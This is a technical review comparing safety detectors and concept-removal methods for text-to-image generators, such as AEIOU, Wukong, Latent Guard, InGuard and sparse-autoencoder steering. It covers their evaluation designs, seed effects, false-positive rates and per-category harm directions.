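| AEIOU (CLIP-L) | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
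| NSFW text classifier | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Latent Guard | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

AEIOU scored far above the two general-purpose text classifiers in the earlier tests but below both on every dataset in the new ones. The cause is probably specific to AEIOU, either in how it learns or in how Liu and colleagues ran it, because harder tests would probably have lowered the classifiers' scores a lot too. The score of OpenAI's classifier fell only a little, and the other's did not fall.

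The second possibility deserves some weight because Liu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, were promoting their own method and had little reason to get the best out of the other team's detector. Liu and colleagues used AEIOU's official settings but don't say which prompts they used to compute its directions. If they used the printed formula for the scatter, their detector would also have been weaker than the one Wang and colleagues describe.

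The reported score of 0.68 on I2P is odd because Liu and colleagues say they added COCO captions to their test data, though not how many. If they added as many captions as there were I2P prompts, captions would make up about 60% of the safe examples. A detector that separated captions from I2P prompts as well as AEIOU did in the original tests would then score at least 0.79, even if it guessed at random among the I2P prompts. The score of 0.68 therefore means either that the I2P test contained few captions or that this copy of AEIOU did not work like the original.

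The two teams' results differ even more on prompts designed to evade detection. Wang and colleagues report catching about 99% of the prompts that existing attacks produce, while Liu and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.4 on such prompts, which is worse than guessing.

### What a prompt cannot determine

The most important design difference is how the two teams determine the correct labels. Wang and colleagues label a prompt by the collection it came from, which counts every prompt in I2P as NSFW. Liu and colleagues instead label the image that Stable Diffusion XL generates from the prompt. They used the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini to check whether the image contained any of seven kinds of unsafe content, and OpenAI's multimodal moderation model as a second check. They also checked about 10% of the images in Wukong-demons by hand.

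These labels can differ because the generator starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. One prompt in Wukong-demons begins "She traced her fingers along his bare flesh". With seed 0 it produced a close-up of hands that the labelling model classified as safe, and with seed 1 it produced hands that the model classified as sexual, which also shows how fine the model's distinctions can be. A detector that reads only the prompt has to give both pictures the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

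This is common. Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and found the following.

| | CoPro | I2P | Wukong-demons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images that were unsafe | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Share of prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten | 56% | 83% | 90% |

Most I2P prompts can produce an unsafe picture, but usually don't. When the labels come from the pictures, even the best possible detector that uses only the prompt would therefore have an AUC below 1.

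By a rough calculation, a detector that scored each I2P prompt by its exact chance of producing an unsafe image would have an AUC of about 0.80 when tested against images from a single seed. The calculation assumes that each prompt's chance is fixed and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Only one such curve gives both an average chance of 32% and an 83% share of prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten. The same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.86 for Wukong-demons.

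The estimate for I2P is probably a little low, since OpenAI's moderation model reached 0.82 on it using only the text. Still, random seeds could account for more than half of AEIOU's drop from 0.999 to 0.68 on I2P and about half of its drop to 0.74 on Wukong-demons. They cannot explain why AEIOU scored lower than the other text classifiers, which have the same limit.

The right kind of label depends on the purpose. A service that wants to refuse certain requests needs labels based on what the user asked for, even if a particular seed would have produced something harmless, while one that wants to keep unsafe pictures off its site needs labels based on the images produced. Wang and colleagues' figures are relevant to the first purpose and Liu and colleagues' to the second, so averaging them would be meaningless.

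### Harmful content or another kind of prompt

The gap may also exist because the direction partly separates photo captions from requests to an image generator, a risk raised earlier. Such a direction would work very well in Wang and colleagues' tests, where all the harmless prompts are captions and many of the NSFW ones are image requests. It would fail in a test where safe and unsafe prompts come from the same source.

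Wang and colleagues added to the problem by removing every caption that contained a sensitive word, to make sure that the captions were harmless. As a result, no harmless prompt in the training or test set contains such a word, so the test would not expose a detector that reacted only to the words.

The results on I2P fit this explanation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the milder I2P prompts and 6% of the more harmful ones, while AEIOU flagged 97% and 99%. General moderation tools may cope badly with the kind of prompt people write for image generators. But when Liu and colleagues tried each I2P prompt ten times, 17% produced no unsafe image. AEIOU misses at most 3.5% of I2P prompts, so at least 14% of the dataset must be prompts that it flags but that produced no unsafe image. It may be responding to real but faint signs of harm in these prompts,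 or to their similarity to other I2P prompts.

Other results are harder to explain by differences between sources. AEIOU caught 99.8% of the NSFW prompts from LAION-COCO, which are themselves captions that a computer wrote in the style of COCO, so their style is unlikely to explain the detection. These prompts are mainly sexual and often explicit, so the result shows that the detector recognises overt sexual content but is weaker evidence that it recognises the other kinds of harm in I2P. The changes in the pictures also indicate that the direction contains nudity and blood. Most likely, AEIOU detects explicit content directly, and differences between sources raise its score on the rest by an unknown amount.

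A few controls would settle the matter:

- **Harmless prompts from the same source.** I2P's prompts come from Lexica, a site that collects users' prompts and pictures. If AEIOU flags about 1% of harmless Lexica prompts, as it does with COCO captions, their style isn't the cause. If it flags 20%, style is a large part of the score.
- **Minimal pairs.** Each harmful prompt gets a harmless twin that differs in a word or two, like the two beach prompts, and the detector has to tell them apart.
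- **A word-counting baseline.** If a program that only counts words also gets an AUC of 0.99 on the same data, the test is too easy to show anything about the encoder.

Nobody seems to have run these controls cleanly on AEIOU, though Liu and colleagues come closest. All the prompts in Wukong-demons come from the same language model and the same instructions, and CoPro contains near-identical safe and unsafe prompts. AEIOU's scores of 0.74 and 0.72 are well above chance, so it probably detects something real when the source is constant. But the labels came from the generated pictures, and many of CoPro's "unsafe" prompts produced safe pictures. The scores therefore reflect both the difficulty of telling similar prompts apart and the randomness of the seed. Scoring the CoPro prompts with AEIOU against their original prompt labels would take little effort and answer the question better than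 either paper does.

Tests of other detectors on minimal pairs suggest that COCO captions can make a detector's false-positive rate look too low. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) used ViSU, a dataset with 5,000 test pairs of safe and unsafe prompts about similar scenes. GuardT2I flagged only 23% of COCO captions. On ViSU, it caught 77% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.48. Because ViSU has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, GuardT2I must also have flagged about 83% of the safe ones.

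Maljkovic and colleagues' own detector, HyPE, shows a similar gap on another dataset. It wrongly flagged 1% of COCO captions, but on 182 pairs built from the prompts of an earlier attack study, its precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.93 imply that it flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. On ViSU it flagged only about 2% of the harmless prompts, but it had learned what harmless prompts look like from ViSU's training set.

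They also measured how well plain CLIP embeddings separate safe and unsafe prompts in paired datasets. On average, 78% of a prompt's five nearest neighbours shared its label, compared with about 50% by chance. CLIP's final output therefore distinguishes many of the paired prompts, but far from all. No one has published the same measurement for the individual heads that AEIOU uses.

Language models have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's hidden state at the last token, much as AEIOU reads the end token. The classifiers learned to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, with the two kinds taken from separate datasets, and were over 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets. A simple program that counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the same task.

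They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful questions to remove only the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled between 63% and 92% of the rewritten questions as harmful, depending on the model and the dataset. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless questions in a different form from the originals, accuracy rose back to 83–100%. The classifiers had largely learned how the harmful datasets phrase their questions. AEIOU might not fail this badly, because it reads a different kind of network and reads it in many more places, but Wang and colleagues' tests of AEIOU have the same structure as the test these classifiers passed.

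Park, Lee and Shim (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for text encoders in *Keep It CALM*. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's pooled embeddings of short unsafe and harmless terms. Using short terms removes most differences in style. The classifier recognised 94.5% of new unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless ones. This is good evidence that a direction in the encoder's output can separate unsafe from harmless meaning without relying on stylistic differences between sources. It also weakens the case for reading individual attention heads, since the pooled embedding was enough here.

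The same classifier flagged 27% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts. This was eight times the rate for ordinary terms. Park and colleagues conclude that harmful and permitted meanings lie close together in the encoder. If so, even a direction with no trace of the source would cause many false alarms for users who want a boxing match or a hospital scene, and tests on COCO captions would reveal little of this problem.

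### Detecting unsafe content inside the generator

A detector that runs after image generation has started can take the seed into account. Liu and colleagues show that the picture begins to take shape at the first step. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" for that step only, then used "A dog is on the grass" for the rest. The finished picture still contained blood, although the image at the first step looks like pure noise to a person.

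The detector Wukong lets the generator run for only ten of the usual 50 steps. The generator's cross-attention layers match regions of the emerging image with words in the prompt. Wukong uses the last of these layers to match the regions with seven words of its own, one for each kind of harm. A small trained network turns the result into seven probabilities, and generation stops if any exceeds 0.5. This takes about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 for finishing the image and then checking it.

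Wukong's AUC was 0.95 on Wukong-demons, 0.88 on I2P and 0.94 on CoPro. The first two scores exceed the rough ceilings calculated above for detectors that read only the prompt, as expected if Wukong detects the effect of the seed. Some of its lead may come from the labels, though. Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on labels from GPT-4o-mini and tested it on labels from the same kind of model, so it could learn what that model tends to label unsafe. AEIOU would not have this advantage unless they also trained it on those labels.

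An earlier detector, IGD, uses the noise that the generator predicts and removes at each step. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) feed the noise prediction from step 5 of 50 into a small neural network, which was 91% accurate on ordinary NSFW prompts, with an AUC of 0.955. They define the task as predicting whether the picture will be NSFW, but they label the data by source, counting I2P prompts as NSFW and COCO captions as clean. IGD therefore has the same possible flaw as AEIOU, because a request for digital art and a caption of a photograph probably lead to different noise predictions whether or not the content is harmful.

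IGD's accuracy also falls from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, and returns to 90% only at the end. This suggests that the detector doesn't rely mainly on visible content, because its accuracy would then probably improve as the picture became clearer. Yang and colleagues chose step 5 because it allows the system to stop early.

The most recent of these methods also uses a concept direction, but finds it inside the image generator. Most generators run twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference between the results so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the internal activations of the empty-prompt run from those of the user-prompt run, which isolates the prompt's effect on that picture at that step. The method summarises this difference at steps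 5, 10 and 15 and fits a separate linear classifier for each generator and concept, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. More complex classifiers did worse on average, so a single direction seems to be enough here.

Li and colleagues tested detectors on nudity and violence in five generators, including two recent ones that don't use the older U-Net design. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Their method, CSTI, caught between 92% and 96% of unsafe prompts. IGD caught between 76% and 91%, Wukong between 76% and 87%, and Latent Guard, which reads only the text encoder's output, between 40% and 43%. The comparison did not include AEIOU.

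The rival methods again did worse when tested by researchers who hadn't developed them. Li and colleagues label the prompts rather than the pictures because they want to stop risky requests even when those requests would not have produced an unsafe picture. Their results show that unsafe requests are easy to recognise from the generator's early activations, but not that CSTI can distinguish seeds that lead to unsafe pictures from seeds that don't. Wukong is the only one of these methods with published results on that distinction.

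Li and colleagues also tested the detectors on OVERT, a benchmark of harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones; the AEIOU paper has no such test. After they adapted the trainable detectors with 200 OVERT prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5% of the remaining prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. IGD flagged about 16% on both, Wukong 18% to 20%, Latent Guard 14% to 16%, GuardT2I 26% to 33% and the NSFW text classifier 38%. Looking inside the generator doesn't prevent false alarms by itself, since IGD and Wukong, which both do so, did no better than Latent Guard.

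Checking the prompt still takes much less computation, and a system can do both. *InGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that averages the text encoder's output vectors and rates each prompt for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. The system blocks prompts with high ratings for pornography or gore before generation begins and, according to Li and colleagues, checks an estimate of the finished picture during generation. AEIOU would suit the first stage, where it would add less than a millisecond and could pass doubtful cases to a detector that uses the seed.

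## Violence, hate, self-harm and other kinds of harmful content

AEIOU also covers harmful content that isn't sexual, but it doesn't extend to harmless concepts. Wang and colleagues built a second version of the detector with a separate direction for each of I2P's seven categories. Their results are evidence about whether the encoder represents "NSFW" as one concept or as several that people group under one label.

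### Seven directions instead of one

The calculation is the same as before, except that it uses each category's prompts in turn as the NSFW set. A new prompt therefore gets seven scores, and the highest becomes its overall score. Scoring a prompt this way takes 0.93 milliseconds instead of 0.64.

| Category | Accuracy with one general direction | Accuracy with seven directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 99.6% | 99.9% |
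| Violence | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Hate | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Shocking | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| Self-harm | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Harassment | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Illegal activity | 93.4% | 97.3% |

The general direction already worked well on every category, which left little room for improvement. The separate directions helped most with illegal activity and self-harm, but did slightly worse than the general direction on hate and harassment. Over the whole test set, the two versions had almost the same AUC, about 0.999.

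Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed result. The first is that the categories share vocabulary, and a direction trained on one category alone makes no use of data from the others. This would explain why results improved for a distinctive category such as self-harm but worsened for hate and harassment, which are harder to tell apart. The second is that the data are uneven in quality.

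The size of the training sets may matter too. About 600 of the 2,000 training prompts were NSFW, which is about 85 per category if they were evenly divided. The general detector was slightly less accurate with 100 training prompts (97.7%) than with 500.

Taking the highest score also makes false positives more likely, because a harmless prompt has seven chances to cross the threshold. If each direction wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and the errors were independent, the combination would flag 6.8%. A stricter threshold prevents this but misses more NSFW prompts. In the results, this trade-off was small. The seven-direction version wrongly flagged 0.66% of harmless prompts instead of 0.85%, but caught 97.6% of NSFW prompts instead of 98.3%.

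It is unclear exactly what the accuracies in the table measure. The seven-direction version caught 95.5% of the milder I2P prompts and 97.1% of the more harmful ones, yet six of its seven category accuracies are higher than both. These accuracies may therefore include harmless prompts or prompts from other sources, which would make small differences between them hard to interpret.

### Telling violence from hate

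Accuracy within a category measures how well the detector separates that category from harmless prompts, so a high score for violence doesn't show that the detector can distinguish violence from hate. The first column of the table shows that the general direction, used for all seven categories, would also have scored between 93% and 99.6%.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. Harmless prompts are centred on (0, 0), violent ones on (3, 1) and hateful ones on (3, −1), and all three groups spread equally in every direction. The first number measures something both harms share, and the second distinguishes them. AEIOU's violence direction would be (3, 1), and the groups would score as follows.

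| Typical prompt | Score on the violence direction (3, 1) | Score on the hate direction (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Violent (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Hateful (3, −1) | 2.53 | 3.16 |

A detector can be good at recognising harmful prompts but much worse at identifying the type of harm. A typical hateful prompt scores far above a harmless one on the violence direction. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold halfway between the typical harmless and violent scores misses about 6% of violent prompts, while choosing the category with the higher score would label about 16% of them as hateful.

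The usual way to check whether a method confuses one category with another is a confusion matrix, which counts how often prompts from each category receive each possible label. Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't include one. Their plots of individual heads suggest that the categories are at least partly distinct, because violence and sexual content stand out in different places. But the plots cover only a few heads, and each compares one kind of harm with harmless prompts rather than with another kind of harm. Measuring how well each of the 144 heads separates each pair of categories would show whether this specialisation is common.

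A confusion matrix would also have to allow for prompts that belong to more than one category. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce risky pictures, gives many prompts several labels. For example, bloody content often occurs with weapons and conflict. In its plot of the prompts' features, violent and disturbing prompts were harder to separate, while most other categories were fairly distinct. Some of those other categories, such as company logos and political figures, have little in common.

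### Matching a prompt to a list of concepts

Latent Guard, an older detector, has to find a particular concept in the prompt, so it is a better test of whether one harm can be told from another. Its developers, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), are a different team from Wukong's. They began with a list of harmful words such as "murder". For each word, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt, such as "a man gets murdered", and a matching safe prompt, such as "a man gets kissed".

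CLIP's frozen text encoder turns both the concept word and the prompt into vectors. A small trained layer then uses the concept to identify which of the prompt's tokens matter and combines them into a single vector. Training moves this vector towards the concept's vector and away from the vectors of safe prompts and prompts about other harmful concepts. AEIOU, by contrast, compares each kind of harm only with harmless prompts.

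Latent Guard compares each new prompt with every concept on the list and blocks the prompt if any match is close enough. An operator can therefore block a new concept by adding a word to the list, without retraining. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues tested this by training on 578 concepts and then switching to a list of 145 new ones.

| Test prompts | AUC, concepts used in training | AUC, new concepts |
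|---|---|---|
| Contain the listed word | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| Contain a synonym instead | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Contain an adversarial string instead | 0.908 | 0.915 |

The small drop for new concepts suggests that the method may extend to other concepts. Ordinary CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept word reached only 0.733 on the new concepts, even when the prompt contained the word, so the trained layer learned something about matching that carries over to new words. But the new concepts were all harmful as well. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues suggest that an operator could add a politician's name, but they report no test of names, styles or ordinary objects.

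When prompts contained the listed word, simple word matching was 89.5% accurate on the new concepts, compared with 86.7% for Latent Guard. With synonyms, word matching fell to 48.2% and Latent Guard to 82.4%.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues also checked whether the concept closest to each unsafe prompt was the one the prompt had been written about, and it was in 93.1% of cases. AEIOU's category results lack this kind of evidence. However, Latent Guard uses a concept to help compute a prompt's vector, and the paper doesn't make clear which concept the test used. If it used the correct one, the vector already contained some of the answer.

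Latent Guard becomes less accurate when its word list is shortened, which suggests that the concepts are separate. On Unsafe Diffusion, an outside collection of safe and unsafe prompts, accuracy was 79% with the full list, 60% with half of it and 55% with a tenth. If every word stood for the same general idea of harm, half the list should have worked almost as well as all of it. However, Latent Guard was trained to keep concepts apart, so this is stronger evidence about its own vectors than about CLIP's. Retests by Wang and colleagues and by Wukong's developers showed that its accuracy also falls on other teams' data.

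### Separate ratings for pornography, gore and protected characters

*InGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, covers fewer kinds of harm but much newer text encoders. Its prompt classifier passes the encoder's averaged output through a small neural network with a shared part and three output branches. Two branches rate pornography and gore from 0 to 5. For pornography, level 2 covers ordinary swimwear and level 5 covers explicit sex or full nudity. The third branch identifies protected characters. Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob each have their own label, and further labels cover associated characters, such as Patrick Star, and other copyrighted characters, such as Batman.

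The table gives the share of prompts for which each branch chose the correct level or label. The last row shows mE5, a separate language model that the team trained for the same task.

| Image generator | Text encoder | Pornography | Gore | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
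| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| None | mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% |

These results show that the averaged output of a language-model encoder contains enough information to rate different harms separately. Of the 10,000 test prompts, 2,400 count as pornographic and 2,104 as gory. The pornography branch must distinguish the two fairly well, because if it only detected harm in general, it would rate most of the gory prompts highly and its accuracy would fall to roughly 80% or less.

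These results don't show that each harm has a single direction, because a neural network can combine the encoder's features in more complicated ways. A vision-language model wrote both the training and test prompts by describing pictures from the internet, and another model labelled them, so accuracy could be lower on prompts written by real users.

The character branch goes slightly beyond harmful content, since it covers copyrighted characters such as Elsa. The test includes difficult harmless prompts, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which describes something similar to Doraemon but not Doraemon himself. But it covers only five protected characters, and most of the prompts that should be caught probably name them. *InGuard* lists hate and privacy among the subjects still to be tested, so it provides no evidence on the two categories that AEIOU found hardest to improve.

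### Removing one kind of harm at a time

Detection can rely on what the harms have in common, but removal may also require knowing what distinguishes each harm from the others. In *DTVI*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) find a direction for each of the seven I2P categories by training linear classifiers to distinguish it from the other six. AEIOU doesn't make this comparison, but DTVI's classifiers are trained without harmless prompts, so they don't learn what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

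In the example with two numbers, the direction that separates violence from hate is (0, 1). Removing it from a violent prompt at (3, 1) leaves (3, 0), which is still far from the harmless prompts at (0, 0). The prompt is no longer specifically violent, but it keeps everything that violence shares with hate. DTVI therefore also subtracts the average difference between unsafe prompts and their safe versions, such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". It then makes a similar correction inside the image generator.

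Tan and colleagues tested the full method on 200 I2P prompts per category with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The number of unsafe pictures fell by 100% for hate, 95% for sexual content, 93% for illegal activity, 89% for violence, 83% for shocking content, 82% for self-harm and 78% for harassment. They report the effect of the text corrections alone only for sexual prompts, where the reduction was 80% instead of 95%, so the results don't show how much of the reduction in the other six categories comes from the text encoder.

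DTVI also removes all seven directions from every prompt, so these results don't show whether removing only the violence direction would leave hateful content unchanged or a harmless battle scene intact.

*When Safety Collides* (2026) reports that the directions for different harms can conflict, so applying several corrections at once can make the generator less safe. Its method finds the harm whose direction most closely matches the one in which the prompt is pushing the picture, and applies only that harm's correction. It repeats this choice as the picture develops. *InGuard* also selects by category when it edits a prompt. For a protected character, it removes only that character's vectors, to avoid disturbing the rest of the picture.

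*No Safe Dose* (2026) tests a single direction for all unsafe content in a generator that uses the text encoder T5-Gemma. The direction is the difference between the average embeddings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts. Unsafe pictures made up 15.6% of the output with no change, 16.8% with the direction removed, and 15.4% with a random direction removed. These differences are about as large as chance would produce, so removing the direction showed no benefit.

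This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the idea, at least for that generator. It is weaker evidence against AEIOU's approach, which subtracts a separate direction in every attention head and did reduce the number of NSFW pictures. But the prompts in that experiment were mainly sexual or bloody, and AEIOU doesn't report a similar test for hate, self-harm or illegal activity.

### One concept or several

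Park and colleagues tried to answer this question directly, using Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They collected 30 words or short phrases for each of the seven categories and found the few directions along which each category's terms varied most. They then measured how much these sets of directions overlapped, on a scale where 1 means two sets are the same and random sets would score about 0.01.

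| Groups compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of harm | 0.028 |
| Unrelated harmless subjects, such as food and animals | 0.021 |
| Different groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

By this measure, violence and hate overlap only slightly more than food and animals do. Two samples of terms from the same category overlapped by 0.34 to 0.65, so short lists alone don't explain the low values.

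However, Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average before making this comparison, so their measure captures how violent terms differ from each other but not how violent terms as a group differ from harmless ones. In the two-number example, the subtraction would remove the shared value of 3. Two categories of harm could therefore differ from harmless content in the same way and still have an overlap close to zero.

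In another test, they left out one category, found the main directions in the other six combined, and measured how much of the missing category's embeddings lay along those directions. The share was far lower than for the six included categories. Part of this gap would be expected for any concept, because they had fitted the directions to the same terms from the six categories that they used in the comparison. Comparing the missing category with new terms from those six would have been fairer.

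Their own linear classifier suggests the opposite, since it recognised nearly all new unsafe terms with a single boundary for all seven categories. AEIOU's general direction also works on all seven. So there is a usable common boundary between harmful and harmless content, even though the categories differ in many ways. A good test of how much they share would be to compute AEIOU's direction from six categories and measure how often it flags the seventh, with harmless prompts from the same source for comparison.

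Language models may represent harm in a more unified way than CLIP does. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) finds directions for 55 kinds of harm in a language model and reports that one dominant direction accounts for much of their structure. Changing the model's activations along this direction reduced harmful answers with little loss of usefulness. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train chat models, unlike CLIP, to refuse many kinds of harmful request, which could lead the models to represent these requests similarly. Generators that use a language model as their text encoder might therefore have a stronger general direction for harm than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP.

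For CLIP, the evidence fits several overlapping concepts better than a single one. The overlap is large enough for one direction to detect most harmful prompts in AEIOU's tests, but that direction may not contain everything that has to be removed. Park and colleagues' safety method, CALM, therefore uses several categories. It pairs unsafe terms with harmless neighbours, identifies which categories a prompt resembles, and moves only the unsafe tokens towards the harmless side. It also applies a correction inside the generator. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate of unsafe content across the seven categories from 38% to 16%.

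It is unclear how much of that comes from treating the categories separately. When Park and colleagues let CALM use all seven categories for every prompt instead of at most three, attacks still succeeded 6.7% of the time, and pictures matched their prompts only slightly less well. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a method that removed one pooled set of directions, but that method also lacked CALM's other corrections. The attack prompts were largely aimed at producing nudity, so they are a poor test of whether violence and hate need different treatment.

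## Sparse autoencoders that learn many concepts at once

AEIOU needs labelled prompts for each concept before it can find a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, first learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled prompts. Users need labels only afterwards, to find the features that respond to the concept they want to change. In principle, a single training run could cover nudity, winter weather and the colour of a car.

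A text encoder has to represent many more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders rely on the hypothesis that it does this by giving each concept its own direction, letting the directions overlap, and using only a few of them for any one token. If that is right, an autoencoder that has to describe each hidden state with only a few features should find directions close to the encoder's own.

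### How a k-sparse autoencoder works

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use a k-sparse autoencoder, which allows at most $k$ features to be active for each token. Its first half turns a token's hidden state $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and its second half tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \text{Top-}k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

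Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly one feature is present. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Top-$k$ then keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction one feature contributes to the rebuilt hidden state. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the autoencoder has four features, with $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and the constants are zero. A token in a prompt about a naked woman on a beach has the hidden state (3, 1, 4).

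| Feature | Direction | Activation after ReLU | After keeping the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Beach | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Nudity | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Snow | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 (was −1) | 0 |

The rebuilt hidden state is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 4). The beach concept is missing, so the error is (0, 1, 0).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors across many tokens. It uses no labels such as "nudity" or "beach". A person names each feature later, after seeing which prompts activate it.

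One problem is that a feature that never makes the top $k$ has no effect on the output, so training never improves it. A large share of the features can end up unused in this way. Kim and Ghadiyaram therefore add a second term to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is an approximation of the remaining error $e$ built using only unused features, and $\alpha$ is 1/32. In the example, this term would push an unused feature towards (0, 1, 0), the part that the active features missed.

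The autoencoder used to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer turns each hidden state of 768 numbers into 3,072 features. During training, at most 32 of these features are active for any token.

### Steering with a phrase

To remove or add a concept, Kim and Ghadiyaram write a phrase that names it, run the phrase through the text encoder and the autoencoder, and add the decoded result to the hidden states of the user's prompt:

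$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\, z_C\big)$$

The activations $z_C$ come from the phrase, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. This stage omits the Top-$k$ step because that step can discard useful information, so any number of features can contribute.

In the example, suppose the phrase for nudity has the hidden state (1, 0, 5). Its decoded version is also (1, 0, 5), because the woman and nudity features capture it fully. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the prompt moves from (3, 1, 4) to (2.5, 1, 1.5). Nudity drops sharply, but "woman" also drops a little because the phrase also activates that feature.

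The method adds the same vector to every prompt, whether or not the prompt contains the concept. A harmless prompt at (3, 1, 0) would move to (2.5, 1, −2.5). AEIOU's subtraction is proportional to the prompt's score, so it would not change a prompt that scores zero.

For nudity, the phrase is a list of nine terms, including "naked", "bare", "exposed" and "stripped". Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the tenth of the text encoder's 12 layers and tested it on I2P. A nudity detector flagged 17.8% of the pictures made without steering and 0.36% of those made with it. With weaker steering ($\lambda = -0.1$), it flagged 2.59%.

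On four sets of adversarial prompts that the autoencoder had not seen in training, steering cut the average share of pictures with nudity from 87% to 4.3%. MACE, an earlier method, did better, at 1.7%, but it requires retraining the generator. The adversarial prompts were not designed to defeat the autoencoder (the P4D set, for example, came from attacks on two older defences), so an attacker who knew about the steering might succeed more often.

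Steering made harmless pictures only modestly worse. On COCO captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better), rose from 16.7 to 18.7. When 22 people compared steered and unsteered versions of 50 safe pictures, they preferred each version about 45% of the time. Steering adds 0.14 seconds per picture.

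These tests show little damage to everyday scenes, but they don't measure the effect on concepts close to nudity. Given the wording of the phrase, obvious cases to test include bare trees, exposed brick and stripped wood. Classical sculpture, swimwear and breastfeeding would be harder tests.

Violence was much harder to remove. On 750 adversarial prompts, 43.7% of the pictures were still violent after steering. The choice of layer also mattered far more than it did for nudity. An autoencoder on layer 4, 6 or 8 left violence in 82% to 85% of pictures, while the worst layer for nudity left it in only 3.85%. The two tests use different prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that success with one harmful concept is weak evidence of success with another.

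For style and object attributes, Kim and Ghadiyaram show example images but report no measurements, so it is unclear how often the method succeeds. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method made a landscape more or less minimalist, zoomed in or out, and added sepia or high-contrast effects. In SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster generator, it removed leaves from a tree to suggest winter, turned a close-up of a dog into a full-body view, and made a car blue. They note that strong steering sometimes changed other things too, such as the style of a bench in the winter scene.

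### Whether one training run covers every concept

Kim and Ghadiyaram stress that the autoencoder needs training only once and that users can then steer any concept, but their own experiments used several autoencoders.

| Image generator and purpose | Text encoder layers | Features | Training prompts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, safety | 10 of 12 | 3,072 | I2P | Measured rates |
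| Stable Diffusion 1.4, photographic style | 11 of 12 | 49,152 | About 4,000 prompts covering 40 styles | Pictures |
| SDXL-Turbo, weather, composition and objects | 11 of 12 and 29 of 32 | 32,768 | I2P | Pictures |
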